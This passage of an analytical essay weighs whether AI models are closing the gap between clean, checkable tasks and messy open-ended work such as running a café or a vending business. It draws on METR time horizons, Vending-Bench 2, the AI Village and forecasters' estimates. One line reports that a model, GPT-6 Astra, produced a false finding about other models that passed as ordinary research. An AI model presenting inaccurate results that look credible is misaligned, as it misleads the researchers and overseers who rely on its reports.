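On the hopeful reading, the gap between models' performance on clean and messy tasks is closing because their failures are getting milder. Wiblin describes their progress on messy tasks as going from "catastrophic failure to mere failure". Models in the AI Village no longer lose track of what they are doing as they once did, which supports this reading. METR's ratings of evaluation design have also improved.

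The change is also visible in ordinary use. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, which he defines as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He still finds the model well behind people in important areas, but says that simple errors and hallucinations are no longer the problem. His definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs, so it excludes much of what Mona has to do.

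On the pessimistic reading, models have mainly stopped making the mistakes that are easiest to correct. An agent that forgets its task or repeats a failed command soon gets stuck, so training can teach it not to. But an agent that never thinks about long-term strategy may do well every day for months while the business runs out of money. Short exercises are therefore worst at teaching long-term strategy, which is what Luna lacks. Progress could slow as mistakes of this kind make up more of those that remain.

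A milder failure can also be harder to catch. GPT-6 Astra's false finding about other models looked like ordinary research, whereas anyone at the café can see that 120 eggs are no use without a cooker.

Models are clearly getting better at messy work despite the shortage of feedback, and on this point the recent record favors the hopeful view. An agent can run a café, even if the café is failing, which is hard to reconcile with the strong pessimistic view that training on checkable tasks does nothing for open-ended work. All the results so far are still consistent with a weaker pessimistic view, that models will keep improving at messy work but stay years behind their performance on checkable tasks.

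### Why nobody can say whether the gap is widening

Forecasters need to know whether AI is improving faster or slower at messy work than at clean work before they can choose between the hopeful view and that weaker version of the pessimistic one. Wiblin considers this one of the most important research questions for predicting when AI will have large effects on society, and he knows of no evaluation that can answer it.

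Part of the difficulty is choosing a unit. In this invented example, a model improves at both kinds of work:

| Measure | A year ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Success on clean tasks | 80% | 95% |
| Success on messy tasks | 20% | 50% |
| Difference in percentage points | 60 | 45 |
| Failures on messy tasks for each failure on clean ones | 4 | 10 |

The gap in success rates between clean and messy tasks has narrowed in percentage points, but the model now fails ten times as often on messy tasks as on clean ones, up from four times a year ago. An employer choosing which work to hand over might care more about the failure ratio, while someone tracking general progress might prefer the percentage-point gap.

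Growth in earnings is even harder to compare with growth in time horizons. The best balances on Vending-Bench 2 rose about tenfold in a year, which matches the recent pace of METR's time horizons, but this does not mean that business and programming skill are improving equally fast. Each model starts with $500, and excluding that money, profit rose 19-fold over the same period. There is also a limit to how much even a perfect player can earn from one vending machine, while a time horizon can grow indefinitely.

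The tests also change from year to year. GDPval switched from human to AI graders, and the AI Village has changed its projects, models and technical setup. METR added its judgment tasks only recently. A change in a score may therefore come from the test as well as the models.

Naam argues that benchmarks are also biased towards clear-cut work, because their makers need tasks that a program can grade. Faisal estimates that the gap between METR's trend and real work has roughly tripled since June. But the size of the gap depends greatly on which models are compared. Naam's gap at OpenAI is 33-fold for matched models but 133-fold when he uses his estimate for the best models available on 1 September.

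Naam's comparison also uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Some of his critics think Anthropic may be far ahead. If so, the gap between checkable and open-ended work could be smaller for its agents, or they could simply be better at both.
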